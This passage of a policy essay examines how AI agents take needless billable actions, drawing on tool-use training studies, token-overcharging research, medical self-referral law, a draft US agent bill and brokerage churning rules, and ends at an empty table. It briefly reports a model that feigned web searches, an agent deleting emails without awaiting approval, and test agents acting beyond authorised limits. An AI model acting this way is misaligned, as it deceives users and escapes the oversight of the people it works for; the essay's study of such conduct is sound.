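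The researchers then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, subtracted only from the scores of right answers. Before the penalty, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so even a right answer that took the maximum of 16 calls scored 0.2, and the model could never score higher by giving up. In later tests, tool use fell by 66.7% in this model and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points in the larger one.

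Most of the calls were evidently unnecessary, but some may have been needed, since the smaller model lost about four points on one set of competition problems. The experiments covered only maths and one tool. A penalty suited to running a few lines of code would be much too low for booking a flight.

Training can also teach an agent to act on an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. In one version, every factual question carried a label that looked like a reference to a web index. After training, adding this label to school maths problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have seen almost nothing wrong.

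Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having a second model judge during training whether each tool call was needed, and they subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each unneeded call. The search rate on the labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy did not fall. Their labels were artificial, and the habit formed only for web search, the tool that the agent had learned to use well. The experiment shows how a needless habit can form, but not how common such habits are in agents that companies sell.

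### When training rewards the action itself

Developers sometimes reward tool calls to get a model to try a tool it would otherwise ignore. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a bonus for successful tool use quickly increased calls in models that examine images, but pushing use to 100% brought only marginal gains. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that had used the tool. The bonus increased both the number of errors that calls corrected and the harm that calls did.

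Training can also reward an action by accident. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists this among the deceptive behaviours the company tests for in new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses they examined in ChatGPT, while their forecasting method had predicted 1.7 per 100,000. ChatGPT's users do not pay for each search, so these calls used OpenAI's computing power and earned it nothing, yet the behaviour persisted into a later model.

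Rewarding only results does not always lead to more actions. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that it led to "lazy searching" in a model that judges long answers, while rewarding tool use even when the final judgement was wrong led to too many searches. In *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images got full marks on one part of its score if it made no tool calls. Answering without the tool was also more reliable early in training, and the model stopped using tools altogether until the developers added a bonus. When actions carry no penalty, their number may therefore rise or fall depending on how well the model can use the tool when training starts. A badly designed reward could also explain why an agent does too little.

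### Instructions, effort and retries

A deployer that buys a finished model can still change how many actions the model takes, for example by setting how many times it may retry a failed step. If a booking fails because the restaurant is closed, an agent allowed one retry takes two actions and an agent allowed five takes six. At $0.10 an action, the user pays $0.20 for the first agent and $0.60 for the second, and neither gets a table. Retries are useful when a connection drops, so the best limit depends on why steps usually fail.

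Written instructions are a crude way to reduce actions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, When2Tool, with easy, medium and hard versions of tasks such as arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing code. With no special instruction, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made little difference. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut nearly half a call per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points overall and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks.

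A more selective method worked better. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state before it replied, whether it would need the tool. They then began the reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and let the model continue. Across six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The models' internal states already contained the information needed to avoid many of the calls. Customers usually cannot see those states, so the company that runs the model would have to apply this method.

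Counting tool calls can also hide bad decisions about when to make them. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve its answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. They compared seven models' answers when the tool was unavailable, required and optional.

In one test, models had to describe people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real conversations. GPT-5.5 chose to search the web in 32% of cases and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. If it had made the best choice in every case, it would have searched slightly more often (39%) and scored 0.94, so its problem was searching in the wrong cases. No real agent could reach 0.94, because the researchers identified the best choice by comparing the answers with and without a search.

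When another model, GPT-OSS-120B, could already describe something accurately without searching, forcing it to search made its answer worse in 32% of cases. Models also often exceeded explicit limits on the number of calls. Wu, Lee and colleagues could predict from a model's internal state whether it needed help, usually more accurately than the model's own assessment, but they were much less able to predict whether the tool would help. A necessity check for agents may face the same difficulty, since a search can be a reasonable response to a real need and still return nothing useful.

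### Who has a reason to repair it

These agents took unneeded actions in experiments where nobody earned a fee for them. Extra actions alone therefore do not prove a profit motive, just as the emergency doctors' low threshold for CT scans did not. The evidence would be stronger if the extra actions were concentrated on the tools with the largest margins, similar to the pattern among Florida's investors.

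How a deployer is paid affects whether it wants to fix the fault. Averaged over three sets of problems, penalizing calls cut the smaller model's tool use from 5.1 to 1.7 rounds. Suppose each round counts as one action that costs a deployer $0.04 to run. A deployer that charges $0.10 per action would lose about $0.20 of profit per problem by making the repair, while one that charges a flat fee would save about $0.14. The first deployer can keep the extra profit by giving the repair a lower priority than faults that lose it money, without having caused the fault or wanted it.

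Choosing between versions of an agent can also raise the number of actions. Suppose one version solves 80 of 100 tasks with 400 actions, and another solves 81 with 600. At $0.10 an action, the first brings in $40 and the second $60. A team that compares only revenue or only the number of tasks solved will pick the second version, and customers will pay $20 more for one extra solved task. If a company picks a version that takes 10% more actions at each of five releases, the final agent takes 61% more than the original, though no single decision looks like an attempt to overcharge. Each release reaches every user at once, and a release that fixed the problem would too.

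### A costlier mode that keeps its customer

A deployer can also deliberately increase the work while still offering customers a better deal than its rivals do. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that run language models for paying customers and choose how much computing to use for each answer. A company can increase the computing by having the model reason for longer, or by generating several answers and returning the best one. Neither method needs new training, so a company can introduce either in a minor update.

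In one example, a customer wants answers to a set of questions, such as diagnoses from medical records, and values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The provider charges its costs plus 25%.

| Mode | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | Customer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $0.0625 | $1.0875 | $1.15 |
| Costly | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 | $0.80 |

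A rival can offer the customer a gain of at most $0.375. The provider can therefore switch to the costly mode, earn four times as much per query and keep the customer. The customer loses about $0.54 and the provider gains about $0.19. Together they are $0.35 worse off, because the costly mode's better answers are worth less than the extra cost of producing them.

Competition limits this kind of waste but doesn't end it. If the rival could offer a gain of $0.60, the provider would have to return to the cheap mode. The model assumes that customers know the average accuracy and price of each offer, value accuracy equally, and choose mainly on that basis. Buyers of credence goods usually know much less, so a real provider might be able to waste more before any customers left.

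The example also assumes that more computing always brings the provider more profit. A provider that could set any price would earn more by charging $1.00 for the cheap mode. It would make $0.75, and the customer would still gain $0.40, slightly more than from the rival. The waste in the example comes from a fixed markup, which lets the provider raise its profit per query only by doing more work.

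Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated such markets with real models. In one, nine providers offered small Llama and Qwen models to answer school maths questions, and each could generate up to 64 answers per question. The market settled at levels of computing where no provider could gain by changing its own level. The best possible levels would have produced 19% more joint gain. With three reasoning models, the difference was only about 0.6%. These figures depend on the 25% markup and on an assumed value for accuracy, so they are not estimates for the market as a whole.

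The proposed remedy is an auction. A customer submits sample questions, each provider bids a quality and a price, and a platform picks the offer with the best value. The customer pays the value of the winner's answers minus the gain the second-best offer would have given. The winner's bid does not affect this payment, so its best strategy is to choose the mode with the largest joint gain and bid its true cost.

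In the example, the rival would bid at cost, offering the customer a gain of $0.50. The provider would win with its cheap mode, whose answers are worth $1.40, and the customer would pay $0.90. The joint gain would return to $1.15, but the customer would keep only $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 from the costly mode at the usual markup. In the simulations, however, customers gained 29% more in the nine-provider market and 2.8% more in the market for reasoning models.

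The auction also requires someone to measure the quality of the answers, which is easy for school maths but much harder for advice on whether a patient needs a scan. So the auction would be hardest to run where overtreatment is hardest to detect. Artola Velasco and colleagues add that providers might collude, since each provider's payment depends on the others' bids.

### Charging for tokens the model did not generate

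A provider that charges by the token can also raise the bill without doing any extra work. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is possible because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees only the finished text and the reported count, so a token log written by the provider doesn't protect them.

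Publishing the probability of each token would make strange divisions easier to spot. A provider could still overcharge without finding the longest division that looks plausible, which the researchers prove is computationally hard in general. In experiments, a simple program overcharged users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% by splitting some tokens and checking whether the result was plausible. Under two stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the figure fell to 1.8% and 0.28%. The experiments used settings that make a model's wording more varied than usual. They are evidence that providers could overcharge this way, but there is no sign that any company has done so.

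Charging by the character would remove the opportunity to overcharge by misreporting tokens, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proves that if a bill is the sum of prices for individual tokens, a provider can gain by misreporting them unless each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, averaging four characters each, could instead charge $2.50 per million characters and keep the same average margin. It would earn more on text with long tokens and less on text with short ones, since its costs depend on the number of tokens. It would also still earn more from longer answers, so it would still have a reason to produce more text.

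## Payment terms and legal duties that remove the reward for extra actions

Honest metering stops a provider from overstating its work, but the provider still earns more by doing more. Different payment terms can remove that reward, and so can a law against profiting from certain decisions.

### The clinic's agent under different payment schemes

In the scan model, the patient gives up 300 in money and risk for a scan, which is worth doing when the chance of a useful finding exceeds 0.15. Suppose each scan costs the clinic 50 to run and an insurer pays the clinic, so the patient gives up the same 300 under every payment scheme. The table shows how high the chance of a useful finding must be before the clinic's agent orders a scan, when the agent counts half of the clinic's gain and when it counts all of it.

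| What the insurer pays | Clinic's gain from ordering a scan | Threshold at half weight | Threshold at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 for each scan | 200 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A fixed sum per patient | −50 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| A fixed sum per patient, plus 50 for each scan | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 for each scan, plus 200 for each scan avoided | −200 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 333 for each useful finding | 333p − 50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

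If the insurer pays a fixed sum and covers the cost of each scan, the clinic earns the same whether or not the agent orders one, and the threshold returns to 0.15. Paying 200 for each scan avoided has the same effect as paying WISeR's reviewers for refusals. At full weight, this payment raises the threshold to 0.25, and some patients miss scans they need.

The insurer cannot see how much weight the agent gives to the clinic's profit. A strong argument for paying the clinic only the cost of each scan is that this removes the reward for extra scans whatever that weight is.

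Paying for useful findings also works at any weight, because a patient with a 0.15 chance of one brings in 50 on average, exactly what the scan costs. But the insurer has to set the right fee, since at 1,000 per finding the threshold at full weight would be about 0.12. The insurer also has to trust whoever decides what counts as useful. Spine scans often show harmless wear, and if the clinic could bill for that in half of its otherwise clean scans, the threshold would fall to about 0.085.

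A cap limits the number of scans but keeps the fee for each one. Suppose the clinic sees 100 patients a month whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 70 of them should have a scan. With a fee of 250 and a cap of 70 scans, an agent that takes patients as they arrive will scan everyone above 0.05 and reach the cap at about the 78th patient. The cap is exactly the right number and it limits the bill, but about 16 of the scans go to patients who should not have had one, and about 16 patients who should have had one miss out.

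Each scheme suits a different kind of work. Per-action fees do little harm when the customer knows how many actions a job needs. A business that wants 500 invoices copied into a new system will notice a bill for 900. A cap suits open-ended work for one user, such as researching a purchase, because the user can decide beforehand how much the answer is worth. Flat fees suit tasks that recur often enough for a customer to notice careless work.

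Outcome pricing suits results that the customer can confirm without the deployer's help, such as a refund arriving in a bank account. It suits customer service less well if a customer's silence counts as success. When nobody can tell afterwards whether an action was necessary, as with the scan, equal margins are probably the best choice.

| Payment term | Likely evasion | Counter | Evidence so far |
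|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the bill for a task | Splitting one task into several | Apply the cap to everything the user asked for, and enforce it in the billing software | Medicare's 2007 cap limited the price of a scan, not the number; untested for agents' bills |
| Flat fee | Doing too little, or charging separately for costly actions | Let customers leave without penalty, and check some tasks for omissions | Randomised trial of prepaid care in medicine; none published for agents |
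| Outcome pricing | A generous definition of success | Let the customer confirm the result, and refund charges for cases that reopen | In commercial use, without a published comparison |
| Equal margins | Buying from a sister company at an inflated "cost" | Use the lowest outside price as the cost | In laboratory games, some sellers still overtreated |

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more elaborate cap. The people an agent affects would vote with a special currency on whether it may run. Their support would release a computing budget, up to a ceiling certified by outside experts. The scheme exists only as a mathematical model, and Chandra and colleagues concede that a commercial platform may have no reason to adopt it. The scheme also limits only how much an agent can do in total, so the agent could still waste actions within its budget.

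### Keeping the decision apart from the profit

Changing an agent's price achieves little if its deployer also earns money from the agent's actions. The clinic could offer its agent for free and still earn 200 on every scan. The ban on self-referral is meant to stop whoever decides on an action from profiting from it, but the in-office exception let doctors keep the profit by bringing the scanner into their practice.

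A similar rule for AI could forbid an agent from choosing a paid service for a user if that choice earns its deployer more money. The rule would have to treat companies under common ownership as one deployer, or a clinic could avoid it by moving its scanner into a sister company. It would also have to count rent, discounts and commissions as earnings, since doctors turned to leases when they could not profit from shares.

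A deployer that sells the service itself could comply by letting an unconnected company's agent make the decision, by supplying the service at cost, or by charging one price for the whole job. In 2010, Winter suggested a version of the last option for Medicare, in which a service could remain in the in-office exception if it was part of a bundled payment. Medicare never adopted that condition, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

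The rule should not stop a user from asking for the deployer's service by name, because then the user has made the decision. A deployer could exploit this exemption by having its agent prompt the request, for instance by asking "Shall I book you into our scanner?" To prevent that, the exemption could cover only requests that users make before the agent mentions the service.

Recent evidence shows that separating the ordering of scans from their interpretation is associated with fewer scans. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026) describes a study of 24.2 million Medicare office visits between 2021 and 2023. The odds of a scan within 30 days were 188% higher when the clinician who ordered it also read the image. If 10 in 100 visits led to a scan when a radiologist read the images, about 24 in 100 would when the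 ordering clinician read them.

The gap probably overstates what separation would achieve, because the American College of Radiology founded the institute that carried out the study and because clinicians who like imaging may be more likely to learn to read it. Separation can also cause undertreatment, which rose in the laboratory experiment by nearly as much as overtreatment fell.

### An exception that requires proof

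A complete ban would also stop some useful services, so a good rule needs an exception for services that are actually convenient. Medicare's exception never required a practice to show that patients got their scans sooner.

*Does self-referral for imaging actually yield “same-day service”?* (2009) used Medicare claims from 2005 to check how often an in-office scan took place on the day of a visit to the same doctor.

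| Type of self-referred imaging | Share on the same day as a visit |
|---|---|
| Chest and orthopaedic X-rays | Nearly 75% |
| Other X-rays and ultrasound | 28–35% |
| CT | 25% |
| MRI | 14% |
| Nuclear medicine | 12% |

Only the simplest X-rays would have passed Winter's 50% test. A practice could have tried to raise its score by booking a short visit on the day of each MRI. A better test would count only scans done on the day the doctor first ordered them.

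Speed would prove little for an AI agent, so its deployer would have to show a different advantage, such as fewer failed bookings. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings a month through its deployer's own paid service. An outsider could pick 50 at random and have the agent make them through a competitor. If the deployer's service did no better than the competitor's on the promised measure, the deployer would lose the exception.

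Fifty bookings would reveal only a large difference. Even failure rates of 2% and 10% would produce only about one and five failures, so the deployer would need to combine several months of results. This is only a proposal, but it is easier to carry out with software than with scanners because no patient has to travel for the comparison.

### How far existing law reaches

US law already limits some rewards for extra actions. The Anti-Kickback Statute applies to software companies, as the Practice Fusion case showed, but only when a federal health programme covers the care, and prosecutors must prove intent. If the clinic's agent orders a scan under a doctor's authority, the order probably counts as that doctor's referral, and the in-office exception would then protect it.

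Consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of connections that might affect how much people trust a recommendation, which would seem to include commissions. But Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mainly concerned false advertising, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims about its AI lawyer. They argue that the FTC could treat harmful steering as unfair, as it has treated manipulative web design, though it has not yet tried this with agents.

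Agency law requires a person acting for someone else to put the other person's interests first, but it does not impose this duty on software, which it treats as a tool of whoever uses it. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the company behind the software, because the user does not directly control what that company does.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of agents. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, such as referral fees, that could influence an agent's decisions. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before an agent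 took certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, starting in fields such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough because users may never see the options an agent rejected. They say private lawsuits would not be enough either, since users rarely notice the harm and each loses little. The brief therefore also proposes that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC.

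This would cover a clinic's agent that sends patients to the clinic's own scanner against their interests. It applies less well to an agent that takes six steps when three would do. None of the steps obviously steers the user anywhere, each costs only $0.10, and the user knows that the deployer charges for them. The brief is about whose service an agent chooses, and it offers much less guidance on how many actions an agent should take.

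### The AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft law that would impose similar duties. The formal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), followed on 21 July as S. 5051. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

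The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let people send an agent of their choice to large online platforms to shop or manage their accounts. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. The agent could not act in ways that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. Users could not waive these duties.

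The draft also handles small harms well, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. A provider whose agent took one needless $0.10 action for each of 100,000 users would gain $10,000 but face a fine based on 100,000 violations. A pattern of violations by the agent would count against the provider, so the FTC would not have to show that anyone had ordered the extra actions.

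The draft's ban on self-dealing is worded more weakly. It mentions a benefit to the agent, but the money goes to the provider, which the draft defines separately. A provider could argue that its software gained nothing. Adding "its provider, or anyone who pays its provider" would settle the point.

The draft also lets independent bodies certify agents, and a certified agent is presumed to comply. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from one provider. But a certifier that earned a tenth of its revenue from each of ten providers would qualify, even though all its income came from companies it had to judge.

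The draft lets providers charge users any form of fee, so per-action pricing would remain legal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the draft's duties to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. That seems likely for providers that rely on advertising revenue, because the draft forbids using people's data for advertising. A provider that charges per action would have less reason to change, unless the FTC treated unnecessary actions as harm.

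The duties would also apply only to agents that act for users on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. They would usually not cover the clinic's agent or an agent that a business runs on its own customer records.

### The rules on excessive trading

Stockbrokers who earn a commission on every trade face the same temptation as a deployer that charges by the action. Each trade may look reasonable even if the year's trading ruins the customer. Under a 2019 rule from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a broker must have good reason to believe that the trades recommended to a customer are not excessive when taken together, even if each one would serve the customer well on its own (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*).

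Regulators mostly measure excessive trading by turnover and the cost-to-equity ratio. Turnover is the value of an account's purchases in a year divided by the average amount invested. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account needs to cover commissions and other costs. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in *Quantitative Suitability* (2018) that a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading.

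Suppose a customer with $100,000 invested pays a 3% commission on every purchase and sale. At a turnover of 6, the broker buys $600,000 of shares in a year and sells about as much. The commissions come to $36,000, so the investments must gain 36% that year for the customer to break even.

These figures are warning signs, and the level that counts as excessive depends on the customer. Decisions that FINRA cites found a ratio of 8.7% excessive for cautious investors but accepted a turnover of 9.6 for speculative investors who could afford the losses. Regulators must prove intent or recklessness only when they accuse a broker of churning, the fraudulent form of excessive trading.

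FINRA's own rule used to apply only if the broker controlled the account, for instance because the customer could not evaluate the broker's advice. Customers in effect had to admit they were unsophisticated, and FINRA concluded that the control requirement protected bad brokers. The SEC left that requirement out of its 2019 rule. A law on AI agents that excused a deployer whenever the user had clicked "approve" would protect bad deployers in the same way.

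A recent case shows how such a rule can fail. FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) concerns Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage that settled without admitting or denying the findings. Between 2018 and 2023, two of its brokers traded so heavily that 20 customers' accounts needed yearly returns between 35% and 112% to break even. In 15 of those accounts, costs came to about $2.05 million and losses to about $2 million, which suggests the trades would have roughly broken even without the costs. The firm's supervisors never calculated the ratios.

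The firm also charged $99 a trade on top of its percentage commission. In 2015 the SEC told the firm that a large part of this "handling fee" was commission, and the firm renamed the fee a "service charge". At least two customers believed that the $99 was the whole commission. A rule for AI agents should therefore define a fee by who receives the money, regardless of its name on the bill. The billing software should calculate the warning figures.

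A deployer could calculate a cost ratio for some tasks. If a user pays $12 for searches that save $30 on a flight, the ratio is 40%. Costs in a brokerage account can be compared with its balance, but many of an agent's tasks have no clear value in money. A regulator could instead compare how many actions different agents take for the same task, although this would miss waste that is common to all of them. Nobody has tested either measure on agents.

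Warning lines can save effort because heavy use is often concentrated. MedPAC (2011) found that a tenth of the doctors who used advanced imaging accounted for more than half of its use. A regulator that started with the deployers taking the most actions per task might similarly cover much of the volume of actions with few investigations.

The 2019 rule also requires firms to eliminate sales quotas, contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited time. For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on staff targets for raising the number of paid actions per task. Such a ban is clear and cheap to follow, and Health Stop's experience with bonuses suggests it could matter. A company might get around it by setting a target for revenue per customer instead, so the ban would need to cover any target that staff can meet by making an agent do more.

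### Costs, integrated services and competition

Rules like these cost money to follow, and small deployers would find it hardest to pay for lawyers and separate accounts. The extra cost may be modest for companies that already meter every action for billing. FINRA expected that widening its rule on excessive trading would add little expense, because firms were already reviewing accounts.

A more serious objection is that separation could break up services that work better together. *Imaging Self-Referral Associated With Higher Costs And Limited Impact* (Hughes, Bhargavan and Sunshine, 2010) found shorter illnesses only with some self-referred X-rays, and also measured the cost.

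The benefit appeared with X-rays for chest pain, respiratory disease and sinusitis. Self-referral was associated with 27–40% higher imaging costs per episode and 4–10% higher total costs, depending on the type of imaging. Sinusitis patients whose doctors self-referred for X-rays were ill for 1.3 fewer days, at an extra cost of $3.92.

The American College of Radiology employed all three researchers, and Hughes and colleagues did not count the convenience of a single trip as a benefit. Still, the finding that other doctors' X-rays had a benefit deserves some credit, because it came from radiologists with a stake in the opposite result. It supports an exception for services that deliver a measurable benefit but gives little reason to protect the rest.

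ASNC, a society of heart-imaging specialists, reports in *Milliman Study Provides New Evidence Against In-Office Ancillary Restrictions* that an analysis of Medicare claims from 2008 to 2012, commissioned by the American Medical Association, found no sign that self-referral raised spending. ASNC objects that GAO looked only at doctors' claims, while this analysis included hospital outpatient departments. That is a fair criticism of GAO's totals, but not of its comparison of individual doctors, which included hospital scans.

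Critics can also reasonably complain that words such as "detriment" and "reasonable expectations" are vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill does not settle who should bear the loss.

Brokerage law had the same problem and gradually became more precise. The SEC was deciding cases about excessive trading by 1945, and by 1980 a federal appeals court had recognised turning over an account six times a year as a sign of excess. Lawmakers could shorten that wait by starting with rules that need little interpretation, such as bans on undisclosed commissions and on targets for paid actions, and letting courts develop the broader duty case by case.

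Competition is the main alternative to legal duties, since users could leave an agent that wastes their money. Warner's bill relies on both, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents it as a way to open digital markets to competing agents that owe their users loyalty. Even the competition provisions may be difficult to pass, since Warner's similar ACCESS Act of 2019 failed to advance, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

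Competition did not protect Reid & Rudiger's customers, who were free to move to any other broker. On most trades, the firm's confirmations gave its markup in dollars per share, but not the total or the percentage. A customer who bought 10,000 shares at a markup of $0.90 had to multiply the two to learn that the charge was $9,000. If sellers of AI agents had to state the total cost of each task, users could compare sellers more easily.

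## Checks, records and tests that reveal extra actions

A patient cannot renegotiate how an insurer pays the clinic, and a small business usually has to accept a vendor's price list, but people can still look for extra actions. This is easier with an agent than with a doctor because software can record every step, and an auditor can give the agent the same patient's case twice, whereas a doctor would remember the first visit.

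### A marker on every profitable action

GAO wanted Medicare claims to show which scans were self-referred. An agent's log can carry a similar marker on every action that earns the deployer money, with more detail than a claim has room for. The entry for a back scan might look like this:

| Item in the log | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | MRI of the lower back |
| Charge | 250, to the insurer |
| What the clinic earns after costs | 200 |
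| Reason, written before the order | Pain for eight weeks, numbness in the left foot |
| Alternative | Exercises and another visit in six weeks |

The deployer first lists the agent's tools and what it earns from each, including earnings through related companies. Each time the agent uses a tool, the ordering software logs the amount from this list. The agent records its reason for using the tool but does not see the amount, because that might influence its decision. The software immediately sends a copy of each entry to the customer or an outside auditor, so the deployer cannot quietly change the log later.

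The health department objected that GAO's marker would be complex and that referrals could be mislabelled. Both objections are weaker for AI agents. An agent with a dozen tools needs only a list of a dozen amounts, updated when prices change, and nobody has to label individual orders. Companies that charge by the action already count every action for billing.

A deployer could still falsify its list of earnings per action. If a scanner manufacturer pays the clinic 60,000 at the end of the year for reaching 1,000 scans, the clinic could leave out that payment, which is worth 60 per scan. It could also pay a sister company an inflated rent for the scanner, so that its own margin appears to be zero. Purdue's fixed payment to Practice Fusion would not have appeared on such a list.

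An auditor can find some of the profit missing from the log by comparing the log with the clinic's accounts. If the markers for one quarter add up to 40,000 and the accounts show a profit of 52,000 on the same scans, the clinic has to explain the 12,000 difference. The auditor could also ask outside sellers what they paid. This is difficult now because an agent typically uses its user's credentials, so a shop or bank sees only the user, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. They propose credentials that would also identify the deployer and specify what the agent is allowed to do.

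The reason is the least reliable part of the entry. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any scan, and that reason may have little to do with why the agent ordered the scan. But a reviewer can check the facts it cites against the patient's file. If the agent mentions numbness and the file does not, the order needs further review, whatever the agent's motive was.

### Choosing which actions to check

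Checking whether every step is necessary before an agent takes it would make the agent too slow to be worth using. Advance checks make most sense for actions that are expensive, hard to undo or profitable for the deployer. An MRI scan, for example, is both expensive and profitable. A reviewer can check cheap, reversible steps afterwards.

Users can set some limits before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for an agreed scope for each longer task. The scope can list the tools the agent may use, a spending limit and a time when it must stop. In one example, an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and waits for the user to agree. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial steps may teach them to approve everything.

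An agent can make unnecessary purchases without exceeding its budget, so some actions need a check even when they are within it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the latest Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A clinic could similarly let its agent book routine visits alone but hold for review any order that earns the clinic more than 20.

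The hold should be built into the ordering software, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher who told an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent deleted emails without waiting. If the scanner's booking system accepts only orders with a reviewer's approval, the agent cannot skip the check.

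For each held order, the software should send the reviewer the patient's file as well as the agent's summary, since the summary may contain errors. The reviewer should see only what the agent could have known at the time, not what the clinic would earn. Urgent cases need an exception. For example, a patient with signs of a compressed spinal cord should go straight to the scanner, and the reviewer can examine the order the next day.

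For everything else, a random sample is enough. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 cheap actions in a month, and a reviewer examines 200 of them and finds that 30 were unnecessary. The reviewer can estimate that 15% of all the actions were unnecessary, give or take about 5 percentage points, or between 1,000 and 2,000 actions. The sample should also include cases in which the agent decided not to act, so the log has to record those decisions.

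### Who reviews, and how to pay them

A scan needs a reviewer who has medical training and no share in the scanner's income. A second AI agent could check cheaper actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that FedEx is organising its agents into managers, workers and auditors. But if the deployer also supplies the auditor, the deployer profits from every action the auditor approves. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

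The reviewer should earn the same fee for an approval as for a refusal. WISeR pays its reviewers for refusals, which gives them a reason to refuse necessary care. Paying for approvals instead would encourage them to approve the clinic's extra scans.

An equal fee may not be enough if the clinic hires the reviewer, because the clinic can replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one. The reviewer's future income would then still depend on approvals. The insurer or a regulator should therefore choose the reviewer, ideally at random from a qualified group.

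A fixed fee per case also rewards haste. To catch hasty reviewers, whoever assigns the work can mix in some cases that several doctors have already agreed should be approved and others they have agreed should be refused. A reviewer who gives every case the same answer will get some of these wrong.

### The same patients with different earnings

Reviews can find unnecessary scans, but they do not show whether the clinic's earnings caused them. To test that, an auditor can run the same agent on the same cases and change only what the clinic earns:

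1. Collect past cases, most of them doubtful, and have independent doctors decide which patients needed a scan.
2. Write three versions of the agent's instructions that differ in one sentence. The clinic earns 200 on each scan, earns the same with or without a scan, or loses 200 on each scan.
3. Run the agent on every case with each version, starting afresh each time and using a simulated ordering system.
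4. Compare the number of scans, and how many of them the doctors thought necessary.

Testing on a simulated system matters because a test can itself cause damage. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test in 19 of 122 test cases.

If the deployer earns commissions from outside suppliers, the auditor should also vary which supplier pays. In their flight-booking experiments, Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not be mistaken for favouritism towards sponsors.

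Here are some invented results for 300 patients, of whom the doctors thought 80 needed a scan.

| What the clinic earns on a scan | Scans ordered | Necessary scans | Unnecessary scans | Necessary scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
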